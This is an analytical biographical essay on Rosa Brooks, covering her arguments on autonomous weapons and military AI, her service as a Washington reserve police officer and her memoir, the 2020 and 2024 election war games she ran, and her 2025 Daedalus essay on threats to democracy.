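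Brooks's position on autonomous weapons was the less popular one among philosophers. *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2015), which defends the weapons in some circumstances, describes opponents as having dominated the debate. It says that defenders such as Arkin had argued mainly that the weapons could reduce deaths.

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* extends the dispute to policing, where the same machines could easily be used and the stricter rules of human rights law apply. Brooks's argument does not cover this use, because police have no right to shoot people merely for belonging to an armed group, however well a machine can identify them.

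### Cheaper attacks

Replying to Brooks in 2013, Mills, a Marine Corps lieutenant writing in a personal capacity, accepted nearly everything she had said about the technology. Mills thought machines might well come to judge better than people, and that they would save American lives and might save civilians too. Ben FitzGerald, another speaker on the panel, had said the technology would exist soon.

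Mills objected to how people would use autonomous weapons. A war in which the only American casualties were "expensive erector sets that shoot" would attract little public attention, so politicians would find it easier to start one, and there would be more such wars. Enemies who could not change American policy by destroying robots would attack American civilians, the only people left whose deaths would hurt. Mills had joined the Marines so that enemies would fight Marines and leave their families alone.

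A hypothetical example shows how Brooks and Mills could both be right. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and 5 percent of them, or 50, are unlawful. Only 2 percent of machine attacks are unlawful, but because these attacks are cheap and put no pilot or soldier in danger, the government orders 4,000 of them, and 80 are unlawful. Each machine attack is much less likely to be unlawful, but more people suffer unlawful attacks. At these rates, using machines would reduce the number of unlawful attacks only if the government ordered fewer than 2,500 attacks.

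Soldiers who carried out all 4,000 attacks would have committed 200 wrongful ones. A commander ordered to attack should therefore still send the machine, as Brooks's argument implies. The argument is a much weaker guide for a legislature deciding whether to buy the machines, because buying them may change how many attacks there are. The totals also leave out what the extra 3,000 attacks achieved. They might have stopped a massacre or killed low-ranking militants whom nobody would have risked a pilot to reach.

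Brooks had made a very similar point about piloted drones in her Senate testimony. She defends autonomous weapons by comparing a machine with a soldier in the same attack, but she had criticized the drone program largely over attacks that would not have happened without drones. An autonomous weapon needs no pilot, so it should increase any temptation to attack that piloted drones create.

But Mills's argument would also count against body armor and field hospitals, which reduce American deaths in war, and hardly anyone wants soldiers to die so that politicians will hesitate to go to war. There are better ways to make a war hard to start, including repealing the 2001 law, as Brooks had suggested to the senators. The prediction about civilians is also less certain than Mills makes it sound. Terrorist groups already attack civilians, as Mills grants, and a state that destroys enough of its enemy's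 machines can win territory without attacking civilians.

### A weapon that obeys the law perfectly

Brooks's later account of the law of war raises a different problem for the forecast. At a New York event for her book in September 2016, she illustrated her account with the duck-rabbit, a drawing that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made famous and that viewers can see as either animal (transcript, Open Society Foundations, *How Everything Became War and the Military Became Everything*, 2016). When a drone strike kills a man in Yemen, she explained, human rights lawyers see a civilian and government lawyers see a combatant. In her view neither side is lying, and the law cannot settle the matter because its categories no longer fit the conflict.

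Her host, Aryeh Neier, a former president of the foundations, disagreed. He said people had always argued over who was a civilian, and that during El Salvador's civil war human rights advocates had used the existing rules to argue successfully that villagers who grew food for the guerrillas were civilians. Brooks thought the recent cases were different because they raised questions about the core of the law, not just its margins.

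If Brooks was right, a computer cannot classify the man in Yemen better than people can, because there is no agreed answer. Someone has to define who counts as a combatant. A machine given the government's broad definition would apply it without fatigue or error, and would fire at the bomb planner at his dinner table whenever the expected harm to his children fell below the limit somebody had set. The forecast makes most sense for a war like Libya's in 2011, where everyone knew who the enemy was, and has little bearing on the scattered conflicts that had worried Brooks since 2004.

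Panic was not the main problem in those conflicts either. In her *Washington Post* review of the 2016 book, available on Truthdig as *How Everything Became War*, former Pentagon official Celeste Ward Venter mentions Brooks's description of the lengthy process by which the Obama administration studied its targets and learned about their lives. Officials who spend weeks on a decision may still be wrong, but a machine that decides faster and doesn't panic would not obviously prevent their mistakes.

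### Military AI in late 2026

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the states that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans remain responsible and that autonomous systems must operate within a human chain of command. American policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not plainly require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that has lost contact with its base may act faster than any commander could intervene. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, are also in dispute over who may set limits on military use. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company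 a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic has challenged in a federal appeals court.

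## Georgetown Law, police service and later work on threats to democracy

The Hoover Institution says Brooks has been a tenured professor at Georgetown since 2006, while the legal directory Justia dates her professorship from July 2007. Both can be right, because she spent her first year on leave at the Open Society Institute, where her CV lists her as special counsel to the president from August 2006 to July 2007. At Georgetown she has taught constitutional law, international law, national security law, and criminal law and procedure. She was associate dean for graduate programs from 2016 to 2018 and later associate dean for centers and institutes.

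In March 2019 Brooks became the first holder of the Scott K. Ginsburg chair in law and policy. Ginsburg, a graduate, had given the law school $10.5 million, its largest single gift. According to Georgetown Law's *Professor Rosa Brooks Installed as the Inaugural Scott K. Ginsburg Professor* (2019), her installation lecture applied the argument of *How Everything Became War* to crime and policing. She said lawmakers had made more and more conduct criminal, and Americans now expected the police to be medics, mentors and social workers as well as enforcers.

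She now directs two Georgetown programs, the International Criminal Justice Initiative and the Center for Innovations in Public Safety, according to her faculty page. She is also writing a book about land, power and belonging in the American West.

### Joining the police

When Brooks gave that lecture, she had been a reserve police officer for almost three years. She got the idea in 2011, in her last days at the Pentagon, when she met a woman in her sixties who ran implicit bias trainings and was also a reserve officer. Brooks applied in 2015, according to The New Republic, and served from April 2016 to November 2020. She was required to work at least 24 hours a month.

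Brooks had written about the South African police as a student, but only as an outsider. She told Fresh Air that anyone who wants to change policing has to understand the incentives officers face daily. She said she was also curious, because she could hardly believe that the city would give a law professor a badge and a gun. Her mother, the writer Barbara Ehrenreich, had herself taken low-wage jobs to write *Nickel and Dimed*, but told Brooks that the police were the enemy. Brooks returns to their quarrel throughout *Tangled Up in Blue*, her 2021 memoir.

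### What the academy taught and left out

Brooks took the same course as career recruits. Eight units covered vehicle offenses, one covered the rules on using force, and none covered race. During her training, police killed Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota, and a sniper killed five officers in Dallas. Recruits talked about this in the hallways, but Brooks recalls in Georgetown Law's *Why Professor Rosa Brooks Added Police Officer to Her Resume* (2021) that virtually none of the national debate reached the classroom. Instructors also did not ask what the police are for or how anyone would recognize good policing.

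The academy spent a great deal of time on danger. Instructors played video after video in which someone shot an officer at a traffic stop or a front door, and asked the class what the officer had done wrong. Recruits learned to watch people's hands, to keep suspects out of kitchens because of the knives, and not to let anyone sit on a sofa, where a weapon might be hidden between the cushions. The academy also told them to show respect and empathy, which is difficult while watching someone for signs of a threat.

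Brooks thinks the lesson exaggerates the risk. In WNYC's *Police Reform from the Inside* she says that policing is not among the ten most dangerous occupations, and that taxi and limousine drivers die by homicide at work at about twice the rate of police officers. The figures suggest that officers' fear is out of proportion, but the precautions may be one reason that fewer officers die.

Her better evidence concerns how the fear affects other people. A teenage girl called 911 after a fight with her mother, and reached into her bag for her phone to show that she had made the call. Brooks's partner shouted at her, thinking she might be reaching for a gun. Brooks told this story on the radio as a case in which the girl could have been killed. The book's version has a worse ending than the radio version, according to The New Republic's account. The partner and his sergeant decided that the girl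 was the main aggressor, which made an arrest mandatory, and Brooks handcuffed her. Prosecutors declined to press charges.

On another call, Brooks and a calmer partner had their guns drawn in a dark apartment when a figure appeared at the end of the hallway. The partner kept his gun down and spoke to the figure, a teenage boy who had just come out of the shower. Brooks says she never saw a Washington officer use force improperly, so these stories show how a needless shooting could begin without showing how often that happens. In the book, she suggests that academies should teach officers that members of the public have a right to go home safe. If someone must die because of a mistake, she writes, it should be the officer, who is trained and paid to take risks.

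### A racist system and well-meaning officers

Brooks chose to patrol the Seventh District, a largely African American area east of the Anacostia River and the poorest part of Washington. In her book, she mainly argues that the American criminal justice system is structurally racist, but that most officers are trying to make people safer and often succeed.

One arrest shows how she thinks both can be true. A supermarket guard had caught a woman with stolen chicken thighs and laundry detergent, and she said she needed food for her grandchild. The guard did not want her arrested, and neither did Brooks or her partner. But the partner ran a routine warrant check and found that the woman had missed a court date, so they had to take her to jail. Legislators had written the offense and a court had issued the warrant, so the arrest did not require anyone in the parking lot to be cruel. In a neighborhood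 with few other services, residents also call the police about almost everything, so officers meet far more people whom they may have to arrest.

The officers in the book are not always kind. One of Brooks's partners, a Haitian American, wept after failing to save a man with CPR. Half an hour later, he agreed with a medic that the district's residents were animals. Brooks attributed the difference partly to class, because the dead man came from a solid lower-middle-class family and the partner and medic were talking about people without jobs.

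Brooks would let cameras and unarmed officials enforce traffic rules, so that fewer drivers meet an armed officer. She also thinks a social worker would have helped on about three-quarters of her calls, but only if there were somewhere to send people afterward. Washington's emergency psychiatric clinic usually gave patients medication and released them by morning.

### Police for Tomorrow

In 2017, Brooks and colleagues at the law school and the police department started the Police for Tomorrow fellowship to give young officers discussions that the police academy had left out. For a year, fellows attend workshops on topics such as race, the use of force, mental illness and mass incarceration. They meet activists, high school students and residents of homeless shelters, and each carries out a community project. By February 2021, two groups had finished the fellowship, a third had begun, and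 New Orleans had a similar program.

The evidence of the program's effects is thin. Brooks told Georgetown Law that ideas from the workshops had led to "some real changes in D.C. policies" and that early fellows were doing good things in more responsible jobs, but she did not name the policies. Officers who sign up for a year of difficult conversations might have done so well without the program. She also called ABLE, a Georgetown course that trains officers to step in when a colleague is about to do something wrong, amazingly successful because departments all over the country were signing up. Those sign-ups measure demand for the course, not how officers behave afterward.

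The Nation's *The Misplaced Hope of Understanding Police From the Inside* cites a 2020 study from the New York police, which found that implicit-bias training changed what officers thought but had no demonstrable effect on what they did. The finding may not apply to the fellowship, because a year of workshops requires much more of officers than a training course does. But it means that a change in fellows' opinions is not enough to show that the program works.

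### The critics of *Tangled Up in Blue*

The Nation's reviewer mainly objects that Brooks asked the wrong people. The reviewer argues that an officer's working day reveals little about the harm policing does, and that residents of the Seventh District know far more about it. The reviewer also rejects the picture of officers as powerless, because police unions have great influence and the people officers arrest have even less power to change the system.

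The objection is strong for the book's account of patrols, where readers see residents mostly on their worst days and always from an officer's point of view. It is weaker for the account of the police academy, because residents could not have reported what instructors said in class. The reviewer also thinks Brooks's perspective works best in the academy account.

The Nation's review says Brooks puts her hope in reform through more training or funding, but she told Fresh Air that the call to rethink how money is spent was "absolutely right", though she considered "defund the police" an unfortunate slogan. She also said that the police cannot fix the deepest problems in policing. She disagrees with the reviewer about abolition, saying that crime is real and that few people want no police at all.

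The New Republic's reviewer credits Brooks with unusual honesty and finds her question about who has a right to go home safe her most persuasive. But the reviewer thinks her careful balance comforts liberal readers, who can admire an officer's troubled conscience without asking what the police are for. The reviewer believes that policing openly protects the well-off and controls everyone else, noting that armed officers do not rush to the scene when a manager steals wages.

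Brooks usually answers such arguments by saying that policing is complicated and that the difficulty of the job does not excuse abuses. She also says that people share responsibility for the institutions they belong to. That gives officers and voters a reason to push for change, but it does not answer the reviewer's question of whether an institution with that purpose can change very much.

### The election exercises of 2020

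Brooks was still a reserve officer when she and the historian Nils Gilman founded the Transition Integrity Project in December 2019. They feared that President Trump might try to disrupt the coming election or refuse to leave office. In June 2020 the project ran four exercises with 67 active players, including former officials, campaign staff and journalists from both parties. Seven teams represented the two campaigns, each party's elected officials, the federal government, the media and the public. A team could try any move, the other teams argued about whether it would work, and umpires and dice determined the result.

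The four games, as the Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) describes them, went as follows:

- **Unclear result:** The election came down to Michigan, where someone destroyed ballots thought to favor Joe Biden. The governor sent Congress a second set of electors, and both sides still claimed the presidency on Inauguration Day.
- **Clear Biden win:** Trump's team alleged fraud, then gave up and turned to pardons and business deals.
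- **Trump wins the Electoral College but loses the popular vote:** Biden's team withdrew its concession and encouraged western states to threaten secession. The House awarded Biden the presidency, Republicans refused to accept this, and nobody knew whom the military would obey.
- **Narrow Biden win:** Trump's team persuaded two state legislatures to send rival electors, but four Republican senators recognized Biden and an uneasy transfer of power followed.

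Brooks said every scenario had produced "a giant mess", according to WGBH's *Experts Predict a Giant Mess on Nov 3* (2020). In Democracy Now!'s *What If Trump Refuses to Accept a Biden Victory?*, Gilman said the clear Biden win was an exception, which fits the record of the games better.

The project forecast that Trump would probably contest a defeat by legal and illegal means and might press state officials to defy the popular vote, and that January 6 could become a point of conflict in Congress. All of this happened. The project was less accurate about how institutions would act. In three of the four games, state legislatures or governors sent rival electors, but in reality no legislature or governor did so, and judges rejected nearly all of the Trump campaign's lawsuits. The project had warned that it did not simulate legal strategy in any detail and had too few players who knew state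 politics.

Michael Anton, a former national security official under Trump, claimed that the exercises were a rehearsal for a Democratic coup. In *From Death Threats to Lies*, published in The American Mind, he wrote that the project's report had promised a "street fight" if Biden lost. The report actually warns planners that a disputed election "may well be a street fight, not a legal battle", and it repeatedly calls for peaceful protest. Anton could have made more of the third game, in which Biden's side tried to overturn the result. Still, the organizers had encouraged both campaigns to play aggressively, and the players' moves were not plans for the real election.

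Anton also said that the financier George Soros had paid for the exercises. The Forward's *A former Trump official dreamed up a George Soros-funded ‘coup’ conspiracy* found no financial link to Soros or his foundations in tax filings, and reported that the essay was circulating among antisemitic commenters online.

Judicial Watch (2020), a conservative group, more usefully complained that the supposedly bipartisan participants were Democratic operatives and Republicans opposed to Trump. If so, Trump's moves in the games reflected his opponents' expectations of him. The project conceded a related weakness, that the rules might have rewarded partisan behavior.

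### The Democracy Futures Project

In May and June 2024 Brooks helped lead five more exercises, this time about a second Trump term. The Brennan Center for Justice hosted them, and nearly 200 people took part, including former Trump officials. In *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It*, published in The Bulwark, Brooks reports that none of the games ended in mass violence, and that a plan to detain millions of migrants failed for lack of money and facilities. She worried about a quieter outcome, in which the government forced out generals, investigated universities and audited nonprofits while most people carried on as usual.

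The opposition did badly because lawsuits were slow, protests gave the Trump players an excuse for crackdowns, and the groups resisting them could not agree on a plan. In *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*, published in The New Republic after the election, Brooks urged opponents to form a joint leadership and protect people the government might target. The organizers called the exercises nonpartisan, but one participant concluded in The New Republic's *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy* that the main lesson was to get out the vote for Kamala Harris.

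### The *Daedalus* essay

By the fall of 2025, Trump's second term was under way, and Brooks (2025) wrote about it in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*. Her subject is civil-military relations, meaning the relations between the armed forces and the civilian leaders and society they serve. The framers of the Constitution put the military under civilian control because almost nobody but the military could coerce people on a large scale. Brooks argues that this is no longer true, so a country can have an obedient military and still lose its democracy.

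Brooks begins by disputing that the wars after 2001 gave generals too much power. The size of the active-duty force has changed little in 25 years, and military spending fell from 4.5 percent of GDP in 2009 to 2.7 percent in 2024. Generals often lost arguments, including over the withdrawal from Afghanistan. In 2025 Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and many other senior officers, and she remarks that civilians were "most assuredly" controlling the military. This does not reassure her, because civilian control does not ensure that civilians obey the law.

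The rest of the essay lists other means of coercion, and the evidence for them varies widely. Cyberattacks have done serious and well-documented damage. One disrupted British hospitals in 2017, and another in 2021 stopped work for several days at plants that produced a fifth of American meat. But attackers who want a ransom are not trying to govern, and none of Brooks's examples is a cyberattack that forced a democratic government to change course. Her discussion of engineered viruses is still a warning about the future. She concedes that the effect of AI-made disinformation on elections is hard to quantify, and says only that it could change a result. Her most striking claim, that the military might become "almost superfluous", is conditional.

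Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet network, is a stronger case. The American military and several governments rely on it. Musk declined to provide service in Crimea (in 2023, according to the essay), which kept Ukrainian forces from using it during a planned attack. One private citizen could therefore obstruct an army's operation. But this is only a power to withhold service, and it lasts only as long as the army has no other supplier and no government compels the company to provide it.

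Brooks writes most about the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk led in early 2025. A small team of computer experts took control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the federal government. Within weeks it had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen or canceled billions of dollars in spending, based partly on a rapid review that used AI. Agencies that had resisted Trump in his first term complied without any use of armed force.

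The episode shows how quickly people can coerce others through computers that everyone depends on. It is weaker evidence that such power has passed to private individuals because, as Brooks notes, the team's access and authority came from the president. Hackers with the same skills but without his backing could have expected to be arrested.

The essay follows events only to late August 2025. Brooks says pending lawsuits might change the situation and the long-term effects are hard to predict. She also reports that Trump had sent Marines to Los Angeles and National Guard troops to Washington, and she grants that the older kind of threat "also" looms large. Both points fit poorly with her statement that the military is no longer even the primary coercive threat to democracy. Her final conclusion, that healthy civil-military relations are not enough to protect a democracy, is narrower and much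 easier to defend.

In a passage on policing, Brooks writes that AI and surveillance "may actually reduce the use of force by police", while creating new potential threats to civil liberties. She gives no figures and does not explain how this would work. One possibility, suggested by her memoir, is that traffic cameras would spare drivers an encounter with a frightened, armed officer. The memoir also contains a reason for caution. One of her partners compared the police to ShotSpotter, a network of gunfire sensors, because the sensors cannot tell a shooter's color. The New Republic's reviewer replied that nobody installs the sensors across wealthy white suburbs.
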